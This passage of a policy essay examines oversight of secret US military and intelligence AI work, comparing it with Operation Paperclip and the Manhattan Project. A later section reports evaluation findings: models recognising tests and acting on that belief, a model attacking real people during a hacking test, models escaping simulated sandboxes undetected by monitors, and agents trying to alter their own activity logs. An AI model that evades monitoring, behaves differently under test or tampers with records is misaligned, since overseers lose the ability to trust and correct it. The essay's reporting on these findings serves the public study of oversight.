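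The task force is to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World", and to consult the public, religious groups and AI companies. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force will also carry out a voluntary accord that six leading AI developers signed at the White House. Clayton may let the companies set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards.

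The group therefore focuses more on policy and industry than on running secret programmes. Its members come from more departments than the steering committee's, but they all work for the president. Trump's announcement, as the Associated Press described it, did not mention a report to Congress.

### The Pentagon's renamed AI office

The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the Pentagon's main AI systems, is now called the Super Intelligence Office. In its announcement, reposted by Soldier Systems Daily (2026), the office described its job as giving soldiers AI tools "at speed and scale" and promised that existing programmes would continue.

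Unlike the JIOA's director in 1956, the Pentagon publicly connected the old name to the new one. But the office's new website lists only its head and his deputy, and leaves out other posts that the old site named. Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven. An anonymous source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment the same outlet had reported in August, no longer held the post. The omissions may be temporary while the office reorganises. For now, the public knows that Maven exists and roughly what it costs, but not who is responsible for it.

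The office that has overseen the military's responsible AI work since 2022 was also short of staff. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, which reports findings by Congress's auditors.

Michael has a place in most of these arrangements. His department took control of the AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*. He belongs to the Super Intelligence Force and speaks for the Pentagon about replacing Anthropic, and the law gives his post a seat on the steering committee. One well-informed person can keep several bodies working together but can also withhold information from them, as Monroe Hagood withheld it from Klaus in 1946.

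### Britain

Britain tells the public more about its testing of AI than about its military use of AI. The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, examines companies' models, sometimes before release, and publishes research and some of its findings. The Ministry of Defence published general rules for its own AI in November 2024. In September 2025 it announced a partnership with Palantir, and Google announced a £400 million contract to provide the ministry with secure cloud computing. These announcements show that the ministry is buying the technology and give its general purpose, but they don't reveal which models the armed forces and intelligence agencies run on secret systems, or how well those models perform.

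### China

Most of what outsiders know about China's military AI comes from research papers and procurement notices. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version of Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download, into a tool for intelligence work. Later reports described military interest in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Such evidence shows what the military wants, but a paper about a prototype does not prove that any unit uses it. The rules and test results are almost entirely hidden. Public evidence does not settle whether the Chinese state runs a central secret project to build AGI.

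### Which facts are missing?

The gaps in the American record are in different places for each kind of work.

| American programme | Existence | Purpose | Rules | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial models on classified networks | Public | Public in outline | Partly public, mainly through the Anthropic dispute | Secret |
| Maven | Public | Public in outline | Partly public | Secret |
| Tests by TRAINS | Public | Public | Agreements with companies undisclosed | Mostly undisclosed |
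| Benchmark for hacking ability | Public | Public | Secret | Secret |
| Adapted models | Public in general, not case by case | Public in outline | Mostly undisclosed | Mostly undisclosed |
| State project to build AGI | No public evidence | Proposals only | None known | None known |

Public knowledge of Paperclip had much the same gaps. People knew the programme existed long before they knew its rule on Nazis or how officials applied that rule.

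The table includes only work that somebody has announced or leaked. If a special access programme used an adapted model, outsiders would not know which agency to ask about it.

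## Who checks secret AI work in the United States today?

Since the 1980s, American law has required officials to report their most closely held work to at least a few members of Congress. What they must report depends on whether the work is a special access programme, an intelligence activity or a covert action. Officials need not give special notice of a military AI system classified only as secret or top secret, and congressional committees have to find it in the classified parts of the defence budget.

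### Special access programmes

Under section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon must notify the "defense committees" and then wait 30 days before it starts a special access programme. These committees are the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses, along with the appropriations subcommittees on defence. The law gives them no veto, but they control the department's money and could threaten to cut it during the 30 days.

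Section 119 also requires two annual reports. The report due each March briefly describes every programme and gives its milestones, past costs and expected costs. The report due each February justifies each new programme and identifies existing ones with similar technology or a similar mission, which makes it the closest thing in American law to a register linking new programmes to old ones.

These reports cover money and schedules. They don't have to include test results, the rules for using a system or any exceptions to those rules. A committee could learn what the Pentagon was spending to adapt a commercial model without learning that the model had failed a safety test. Members may ask for more information, but they have to know what to ask for.

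The annual reports may no longer be compulsory. According to a note in the Code, the duty to submit them ended on 31 December 2021 under a 2016 law. Another law may have revived it, and the Pentagon may send the reports anyway, since the committees can demand figures before they approve funding. The 30-day rule has no end date.

The defence secretary can also leave information out of a report, case by case, after deciding that including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give the information, with reasons, to the chairman and senior minority member of each committee, at most twelve of the 535 members of Congress. The text does not let the secretary waive the 30-day wait. A separate section of the U.S. Code lets the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which tests AI models for nuclear secrets, both omit information and waive the wait.

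Officials might try to avoid these duties by choosing a different label. The Pentagon can restrict a secret to a list of approved people without creating a special access programme, using what it calls alternative compensatory control measures. Congress has partly addressed this by requiring similar reports on programmes that use those measures. According to a summary of the U.S. Code, Congress has also barred the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence from cutting off the defence committees' access to classified programmes that the committees could see when the 2022 defence act became law.

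### Intelligence work and covert action

Section 3091 of title 50 makes the president responsible for keeping the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but does not require their approval to begin one. Section 3092, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, puts a similar duty on the heads of agencies. They must report significant plans and failures in writing, and hand over information that either committee requests, including the legal basis for an activity.

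The section sets no deadline in days, and the duty applies only as far as "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters" allows. In practice the agency decides first whether a failure is significant. If an AI system had been misidentifying people in intercepted messages for months, the committees would hear about it only if somebody at the agency noticed, judged it significant and did not think it too sensitive to report.

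The intelligence agencies' version of a special access programme is called a controlled access programme. A 2022 law requires an agency to notify the committees and the leaders of both houses before creating one. Congress added to this law in December 2024.

Congress also checks this work through its control of funding. Agencies can generally spend appropriated funds only on intelligence activities that Congress has specifically authorised. They can move money to a more urgent activity if they notify the committees, but they can never spend it on one that Congress refused to fund.

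The strictest rules apply to covert action, which means trying to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. Using AI to write anonymous propaganda for a foreign audience would probably count. The definition excludes work whose main purpose is to collect intelligence, such as using AI to sort intercepted phone calls. It also excludes "traditional" military activities, a phrase the Pentagon can interpret broadly.

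The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a written finding that a covert action is necessary before it begins. In an emergency, the president has up to 48 hours to put the finding in writing. The finding must name every agency that takes a significant part, and it cannot approve an action that has already happened or authorise a breach of any statute. Both congressional intelligence committees normally receive it before the action starts.

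In "extraordinary circumstances" the president can limit the finding to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior members of the two committees. The president must explain why in writing, give the other committee members a general description, and either open the finding to them within 180 days or justify the restriction again. The president can also delay telling anyone in Congress, as long as the committees are told "in a timely fashion", a phrase the law does not define.

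The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* examines how notices to this "Gang of Eight" affect oversight. In 2003, after a restricted briefing on the National Security Agency's surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", could not consult his staff and so could not evaluate the programme. He added that the briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness. An AI system would be at least as hard to judge without technical help.

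| Kind of work | Who gets notice | When | How officials can narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special access programme | Defence committees | 30 days before it starts | Give sensitive details only to committee leaders |
| Other intelligence work | Intelligence committees | "Currently", with no fixed deadline | "Due regard" for sources, methods and other sensitive matters |
| Covert action | Intelligence committees | Before it starts | Tell only eight leaders, or report late with reasons |
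| Other secret military work | No special notice | Through the budget | Does not apply |

### What happened to the 2024 rules on AI?

All these laws were written with secrecy in mind, not AI. President Joe Biden tried to fill the gap in October 2024 with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* and a companion framework that contained the detailed rules. The framework prohibited agencies from using AI for certain purposes, including:

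- tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights
- inferring a person's religion, race, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
- estimating civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- removing human beings from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

Agencies could put AI to other "high-impact" uses if they assessed the risks, tested the system and monitored it. Each agency had to compile an annual inventory of these uses for the president's national security adviser. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a particular system, with written reasons, if following it would increase the risks or seriously obstruct critical work. These checks all took place within the executive branch, but an investigator with the right clearance would have had lists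 of systems and waivers to start from.

The rules stayed in place for more than sixteen months after Biden left office, until Trump signed a memorandum replacing them on 5 June 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026) rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework was the main guidance associated with the 2024 memorandum, so its rules on prohibited uses, inventories and waivers were almost certainly rescinded too.

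The new memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban on unlawful surveillance repeats existing law, whereas some of the 2024 prohibitions covered practices that no statute clearly forbids, such as guessing a person's politics from their face.

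Detailed rules, including reporting requirements, were due within 90 days, by 3 September. The memorandum assigned them to the White House budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for classified networks. A classified annex was due by the same date. It is unclear whether the government finished either document. The new rules may restore some of the old prohibitions, but if these were in the annex, outsiders could not tell.

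The memorandum does contain a careful waiver procedure, but it applies to contracts with suppliers rather than to risky uses of AI. If the memorandum tells an agency to end a contract, the agency's head can allow an exception for up to a year. The head must personally report each exception in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days, but Congress gets no copy. A rule on risky AI uses needs exceptions like these, with an expiry date and a named person responsible.

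In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC accuses the memorandum's drafters of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The arms control writer Michael Klare instead describes a turn towards caution in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). Klare compares Trump's June directives with the president's own hands-off approach in 2025, while EPIC compares them with Biden's rules. On the narrower question of what an agency must write down before using a risky system, EPIC has the better case, unless the missing policy proves otherwise.

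The government's public lists of its AI uses do not cover secret work. White House budget office rules require civilian agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, but exempt national security systems, such as those used for targeting. Neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies have to publish an inventory of individual uses.

### Who approves autonomous weapons?

The Pentagon has had a rule on autonomous weapons since 2012. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires three senior officials to approve many of these weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The deputy defence secretary can waive a review for urgent military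 need.

The review has a narrower reach than its reputation suggests:

- **The CIA** does not have to follow the directive, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, although the agency has used armed drones.
- **Cyber weapons** are outside it too. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that other rules covered them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).
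- **Some defensive weapons** are exempt. Breaking Defense noted that the 2023 version added weapons that protect unmanned vehicles, as long as a person supervises them and they attack equipment and not people.
- **Software that recommends targets** for a person to approve does not generally need the review.

Targeting software may be the most important omission, since the military seems to use commercial models in combat mainly for targeting. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other leading model inside an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and picks targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring systems like Maven closer to being covered by the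 review. An officer with seconds to approve each target may be doing little more than pressing a button, which weakens the counter-argument that a person still decides.

The Pentagon's update to the directive was due by 3 September, and the June memorandum requires a review every year after that. The new text may already be in force, but the Pentagon has not been open about how it applies the old one. Officials repeatedly declined to identify weapons that had gone through the directive's weapons review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department was still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026 (DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026)).

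The lawmaker in that headline was Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to study the risks to American troops. He worried about friendly fire, and about enemies tricking hastily deployed weapons into causing an incident that would make the United States lose its bases abroad. He asked for answers by 26 June.

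Congress made one real improvement in the defence act for 2026, which requires the secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires each notice to include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a secret annex. The requirement also covers "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by replacing the document.

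The Pentagon could still legally narrow its duty to notify the committees by rewriting the rule. If the new directive exempts more weapons from review, fewer will need a waiver and the committees will receive fewer notices. A notice can also arrive up to a month after the waiver, when the weapon may already be in use.

The same defence act added legal reviews to the information Congress gets about lethal autonomous weapons. It also ordered a team from across the Pentagon to write a common framework for assessing AI models. Under both measures, the Pentagon still does the reviews and assessments itself.

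The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act, finished in June 2026, would go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would put the review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it alone. It would also create a database of failures and near misses, require weapons to keep records of how they chose their targets, and ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch. It leaves out one senator's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. Congress may drop or weaken the committee's proposals before the bill becomes law.

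The committee's draft would also give the Pentagon's independent testing office more work by relying on it to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth cut that office from 94 staff to 46 in May 2025, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds.

### Inspectors, auditors and the privacy board

Each large department has an inspector general, who investigates it from within but is supposed to be independent of its head. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in a single night, including those at the Defense, State and Energy Departments. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could have dismissed them again with proper notice.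 Their successors have a reason to avoid inquiries that would annoy the White House.

The Pentagon's inspector general also has limited power over secret work. The defence secretary can stop an audit or investigation that touches on intelligence, operational plans or other sensitive matters, if the secretary judges this necessary for national security. Congress then gets an explanation within 30 days.

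An intelligence employee who sees something seriously wrong can take an "urgent concern" to the intelligence community's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The director of national intelligence then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director at first withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine because the Justice Department did not think it met the legal definition of an urgent concern. The committees got it after the inspector general told them it existed.

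The Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose auditors twice looked into Nazis in America, works for Congress and does not depend on the president's goodwill. Its auditors reported the staff shortage at the Pentagon's responsible AI office. But the GAO cannot sue an agency for refusing to hand over records about work the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The fifteen-year term of its head, Gene Dodaro, ended in December 2025, and an acting head took over.

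The five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines counterterrorism programmes and has access to classified papers. It would be well suited to review AI that searches intercepted messages. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member, two short of a quorum. In May a judge ordered two of the three reinstated, but an appeals court blocked the order. Even with all five seats filled, the board's remit does not cover AI for weapons or for spying on foreign governments unless terrorism is involved.

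### Courts and records

Courts can review secret work only if somebody brings a case, and people rarely know that a secret system has affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to foreign surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. The government can also keep evidence out of court by invoking the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1953, and this sometimes ends the case.

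Trump's June memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, so a person wrongly flagged by AI cannot sue over a breach of its principles. They would have to base their case on a statute or constitutional right that the agency had violated. Anthropic was able to take its dispute with the Pentagon to court because it knew the government had blacklisted it and could calculate its losses.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves some surveillance, meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. It reviews the rules for collecting and searching messages, so it could ask how an agency uses AI in those searches, but it has no general power to license AI.

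Later investigators will depend on the Federal Records Act, which forbids agencies to destroy records without permission from the National Archives. The act covers digital records, so test results and usage logs should qualify if they document an agency's work. Each agency proposes how long to keep its records, and the Archives approves the schedule. Logs on a contractor's computers are at risk unless the agency has made sure it can get them.

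The Archives' position has weakened. In February 2025 Trump dismissed its head and temporarily gave the job to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who then supervised record-keeping across the government, including in his own department. In March, senior officials including Hegseth discussed an attack on Yemen in a group chat with disappearing messages.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but agencies can withhold those that are properly classified. A 2009 presidential order requires officials to declassify most historically valuable records after 25 years, so a secret AI test report written in 2026 would normally stay closed until the end of 2051. That is sooner than the fifty years it took to release Shute's letter about the JIOA, but most of the officials involved would have retired by then.

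In October 2026 the Pentagon began a pilot programme to use AI in classifying, handling and declassifying its information, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). In the memo announcing the programme, the Pentagon blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction". Faster declassification would help historians, and the backlog is too large for people to clear by hand. But officials may accept the system's markings without reading the documents, including documents about the faults of other AI systems.

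### The JIOA's four features and today's rules

| Feature of the JIOA | Present American rule | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority:** orders from the Joint Chiefs, later a policy approved by the president | Directive 3000.09 for autonomous weapons; the June 2026 memorandum for other national security AI; notice to Congress of weapons waivers | The executive branch can rewrite both documents alone, and most military AI falls outside the weapons review |
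| **Membership:** three service members and one from the State Department | The weapons review and the committee on future AI both consist of Defense Department officials | No other department or independent evaluator has a guaranteed seat |
| **Records:** the office that wanted the recruits kept their dossiers | Agencies must preserve their records; inspectors general and congressional committees can ask for them | The agency using a system usually holds its test results and logs, and no public rule requires a complete list of systems |
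| **Reporting:** no known regular report to Congress | Notice to the defence committees before a special access programme starts; intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" | Officials can limit sensitive details to a handful of leaders, and the notices need not include test results |

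## How far does the comparison between Paperclip and AI hold?

Oversight of secret AI work has some of the same weaknesses as oversight of the JIOA, but overseeing an AI system is very different from overseeing a German engineer. Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of the two, and Paperclip is mentioned mainly in calls to recruit AI talent. Jeremy Neufeld's *Launching Project Paperclip 2.0 to Recruit Top Scientists* proposes an Office of Talent Assessment, in either the Defense or the State Department, to identify leading researchers in AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. Neufeld wants both to recruit these people and to deny them to China, much as Paperclip aimed after 1946 to recruit scientists and deny them to rivals. The analogy deserves some suspicion because nobody has criticised it in print, and the differences matter at least as much as the similarities.

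### What is alike

Officials in both cases gave a rival's progress as the reason to hurry. Wev warned in 1948 that the scientists could end up in Russian hands, and Trump's June 2026 memorandum told agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly. We Are The Mighty's *That time America worked with Nazi scientists* argues that this urgency crowded out any deeper ethical review of Paperclip. That fits the autumn of 1945, when most of the officers at Boston Harbor did not ask new arrivals about their politics, but it does not fit Salmon's case. The JIOA kept his dossier from two departments for three years, which was enough time for a review, so haste was by then more an excuse than a cause.

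Both sets of rules rely on words that are open to interpretation. Truman's condition looked strict, but each official could read "nominal" as he liked. The June memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable" and "controllable", terms that are just as vague until somebody sets a test and a pass mark for them. The rules on autonomous weapons are better because they include a lawful waiver that must be reported to Congress.

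The people who want the asset also judge whether it is fit to use. For AI, they are the company that hopes to sell a model and the agency that hopes to use it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI runs this test itself, and a model must pass before the company's own staff may use it. The Pentagon then decides whether the model suits the armed forces. Michael's evidence that the switch from Claude had gone well was that users liked the replacements.

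Outsiders cannot see most of the records in either case, although AI companies publish far more than the JIOA did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out, claim by claim, why the company thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It names the limits of the argument, including the possibility that models notice tests more often than the company believes. It also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, the system being assessed. Wright Field similarly had Rickhey translate factory papers that bore on his own trial, but Anthropic at least disclosed Claude's part and published its own reasoning beside the review. No outsider has a comparable document for a model that an agency has adapted on a classified network.

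### What is different

Paperclip's investigators were looking for facts about the past, which do not change, such as Rudolph's joining the Nazi Party in 1931. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the U.S. Government Brought Nazi Scientists to America* cites the writer Annie Jacobsen, who says von Braun himself picked prisoners from the Buchenwald concentration camp to work on his rockets. If he did, nothing that happened later could change that. By contrast, an AI evaluation measures one version of a system under particular conditions, so it can go out of date when somebody retrains the system, connects it to new tools or removes some of its refusals.

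AI differs from Paperclip in that an evaluator can repeat a test. A second team can run the same questions on an identical copy of the model and compare the answers, whereas nobody could repeat the events of 1944 to find out which sabotage reports Rudolph had passed on. The case against him came to depend on a secretary who gave two opposite accounts. A false evaluation should therefore be easier to expose than a false security report, as long as somebody independent has access to the model.

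Copying also makes a misleading certificate more harmful, because copies of one model can run in every military headquarters on the same day, while a Paperclip recruit worked in one laboratory at a time.

Today's overseers can also refuse more easily, because rejecting an AI model does not give it to China, whereas sending a scientist home might have handed him to the Soviets. The agency loses time and the use of the model, but a rival gains only the delay. An official with a bad test result is therefore under less pressure to excuse it than Wev was to excuse a scientist's record, unless the agency has no other good model.

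The two kinds of rule also exist for different reasons. Truman's condition was partly a moral refusal to reward people who had served Nazism, and a man could fail it without being a danger to the United States. An AI evaluation is purely a prediction of how a system will behave, so officials who soften one mislead themselves about what the system will do to their own side.

In 1945 the American government held nearly everything it needed to judge the Paperclip recruits: the captured membership cards, the factory papers and the men themselves. Today private companies hold most of the knowledge about leading AI models, including how they trained them and which tests went badly, so an agency may receive a misleading file even if it alters nothing itself. Companies can also object in public, as Anthropic did over surveillance and autonomous weapons. No participant in Paperclip had both the knowledge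 and the independence to do that.

Finally, officials who conceal a secret programme from Congress now run legal risks that the JIOA's officers never faced.

### The evaluation report as a security report

Evaluation reports on AI models serve much the same purpose as the security reports on Paperclip scientists. The JIOA's record gives reason to doubt that an unwelcome finding in such a report will survive, although one did at OpenAI.

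In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. Its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the task it was given and for telling users what work it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the company saw what it considered high levels of deception.

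OpenAI was in much the same position as the JIOA, because it had built the model, wanted to sell it, ran the tests and judged the results. Yet the bad result stopped the release, so a judge with a stake in the outcome does not always soften a report.

Some of the reasons may not apply to secret work. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month, so customers already had a strong model and the company could wait. A replaceable model is easier to reject, just as the Army found Rickhey easier to give up than von Braun. Customers would also have noticed the fault, since people soon complain about an agent that exceeds its instructions on their computers. The product also had a release date, so reporters could ask what had happened to it, whereas a model made only for a classified network would have no public launch to cancel.

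The previous model, Astra, had a more difficult release. In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra the next month, saying that the model had reached the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity capability and that it had strengthened the controls. Releasing it may well have been right, because a dangerous ability calls for safeguards but does not always justify withholding a model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted the release of another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An outsider would need to compare the test results for 6.1 and 6.2 to know whether OpenAI had fixed the faults in 6.1 or had only found a version that passed. Comparing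 the 1947 and 1948 reports on von Braun in the same way would have answered many of the questions about them.

### When an honest file misleads

Even if nobody alters the file, it can still be wrong, because the system may behave differently when it recognises a test. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

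A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring whether it acts. Investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the belief influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of the direction or size of the belief's effect on behaviour. If that is right, readers know that the results need correcting but not by how much.

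An accident at the UK institute in July 2026 suggests that a model can behave worse when it suspects a test. During a hacking evaluation, another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise by tampering with software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people.

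Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it thought the setting was simulated. An evaluator who dismisses such behaviour acts much as Skinner did when he excused Debus's denunciation of a colleague.

Von Braun's favourable background check in 1948 had a similar weakness, since he knew officials were deciding whether he could stay. But investigators who distrusted his good behaviour could look up his SS record at the Berlin Document Center. There is no comparable record of how a model will behave in future, so the nearest substitute is to monitor it at work, usually with a second AI that reads its actions and written reasoning.

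This is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind the UK institute's findings, reports that some of the changes came faster than its authors had expected. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models the institute tested could do this only for problems of about six minutes, so an investigator who relies on written reasoning now has less to read.

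The institute also gave models the chance to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected version, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs and escaped without triggering an alarm in about one in six. When it tried to escape, 45% of its attempts succeeded undetected, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The institute was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and the institute still considers monitoring useful.

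Another model, code-named DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts, and the institute did not disclose whose it was. There may be a good reason, since companies can set conditions on early access. But the American public was in a similar position in 1946, when it had a figure for the number of recruits but no names.

An AI system may also be able to alter the records used to check it. German recruits lied on their questionnaires, but they could not alter the captured Nazi Party membership cards. OpenAI reported that agents running on GPT-6 Astra had tried to change their own activity logs. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found no evidence that they had managed to falsify their reasoning.

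### The case for a small secret committee

Supporters of narrow oversight have serious arguments. A leading AI model can be out of date within months, so a six-month review may approve a model that is already obsolete. Details of what a model can do, such as which systems it can hack, are themselves dangerous, and each extra reader could leak them. Someone also has to be able to settle disagreements between departments. Supporters can also argue that small groups working in secret prepared the way for the atomic bomb and the moon landings, two of the great technical successes of the twentieth century.

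The atomic bomb project is a better precedent than Paperclip for overseeing secret government AI programmes. From late 1941 a Top Policy Group of five men made the main decisions about uranium, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The members were Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, and two scientific administrators, James Conant and Vannevar Bush, who coordinated the work. The first bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, less than four years later.

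Paperclip supports the argument about speed only for the programme's start. The first rocket engineers landed about two months after the Joint Chiefs approved Overcast. Afterwards, officers spent time keeping names from Klaus and the FBI. They also ran short of housing and money, and a secret committee could not easily ask Congress for more.

The argument for keeping reviewers out to prevent leaks is weaker than it sounds. Overcast's code name lasted eight months. Whalen, a Soviet agent, ran the JIOA, and the small, trusted circle around him did not prevent it. The Manhattan Project kept its secrets far more strictly, yet it still had more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to its declassified official history (cited in Aftergood 2014). Many of these may have been trivial, and the large number partly reflects vigilant security officers. The worst leak came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist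 with full access at Los Alamos, who gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. Neither Fuchs nor Whalen was a reviewer, so keeping reviewers out would not have stopped them.

The JIOA struggled to coordinate with other agencies. It could not stop the Air Force from hiring a man the Navy had dropped, and its recruiters in Germany quarrelled with the CIA and the High Commission. The Manhattan Project's Top Policy Group had no such trouble, because its members outranked almost everyone who might have disagreed. On coordination, the wartime evidence therefore favours a small group of very senior people over a committee of colonels.

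But the Top Policy Group was running the atomic bomb project, not checking it. All five men wanted the bomb, and nobody had asked them to certify that the project met a rule written by someone else. Speed and a single point of decision are good reasons to let few people run a secret AI programme. They are much weaker reasons to limit who examines its test results, because this need not slow the work at all if the examiners see the results at the same time as the managers.

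Paperclip's technical results are even weaker evidence about oversight, because the Saturn V's success does not show whether the certificates of the men who built it were true.

### What did Congress know about the bomb?

The Manhattan Project's leaders told Congress very little, but more than the JIOA seems to have told it. Patterson (1945), then Under Secretary of War, wrote in a memo that the project's money came from funds for the Army's Corps of Engineers and from an account he supervised called "Expediting Production". When the War Department needed more, he and Marshall testified off the record in closed sessions of the House subcommittee on military spending. They mentioned the project in general terms and said it was why the requests were so large.

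Congressional leaders hid the Manhattan Project's funding in appropriations bills and told other members that it was part of the war effort and could not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* describes $800 million passing this way when only seven or eight members of Congress knew what it was for.

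One congressman who had been at the briefing nearly gave the secret away. Sam Rayburn, the speaker of the House, saw him talking to a reporter and guessed from his guilty look what had happened. Rayburn took the reporter aside and appealed to his patriotism. The incident supports the fear that politicians talk, but it also shows that secrecy survived one indiscretion, in a project so large that, as Patterson noted, members were already hearing a good deal about it from their constituents.

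Ordinary members of Congress who asked about the Manhattan Project did not get answers. When Senator Harry Truman's committee on waste in war spending looked into the project's unexplained costs, the War Department refused it a site visit, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry. Truman became vice president in January 1945 without learning what the project was for. He received a full briefing only after Roosevelt's death in April, less than four months before the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. He had little time to study the weapon before deciding how to use it, partly because officials had turned away his questions when he was a senator.

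The few lawmakers who knew about the Manhattan Project could not judge the science any better than Senator Rockefeller could judge a surveillance programme in 2003. They could either refuse the money or trust the War Department. Aftergood describes minimal notice to Congress as part of a template that later secret programmes inherited from the Manhattan Project.

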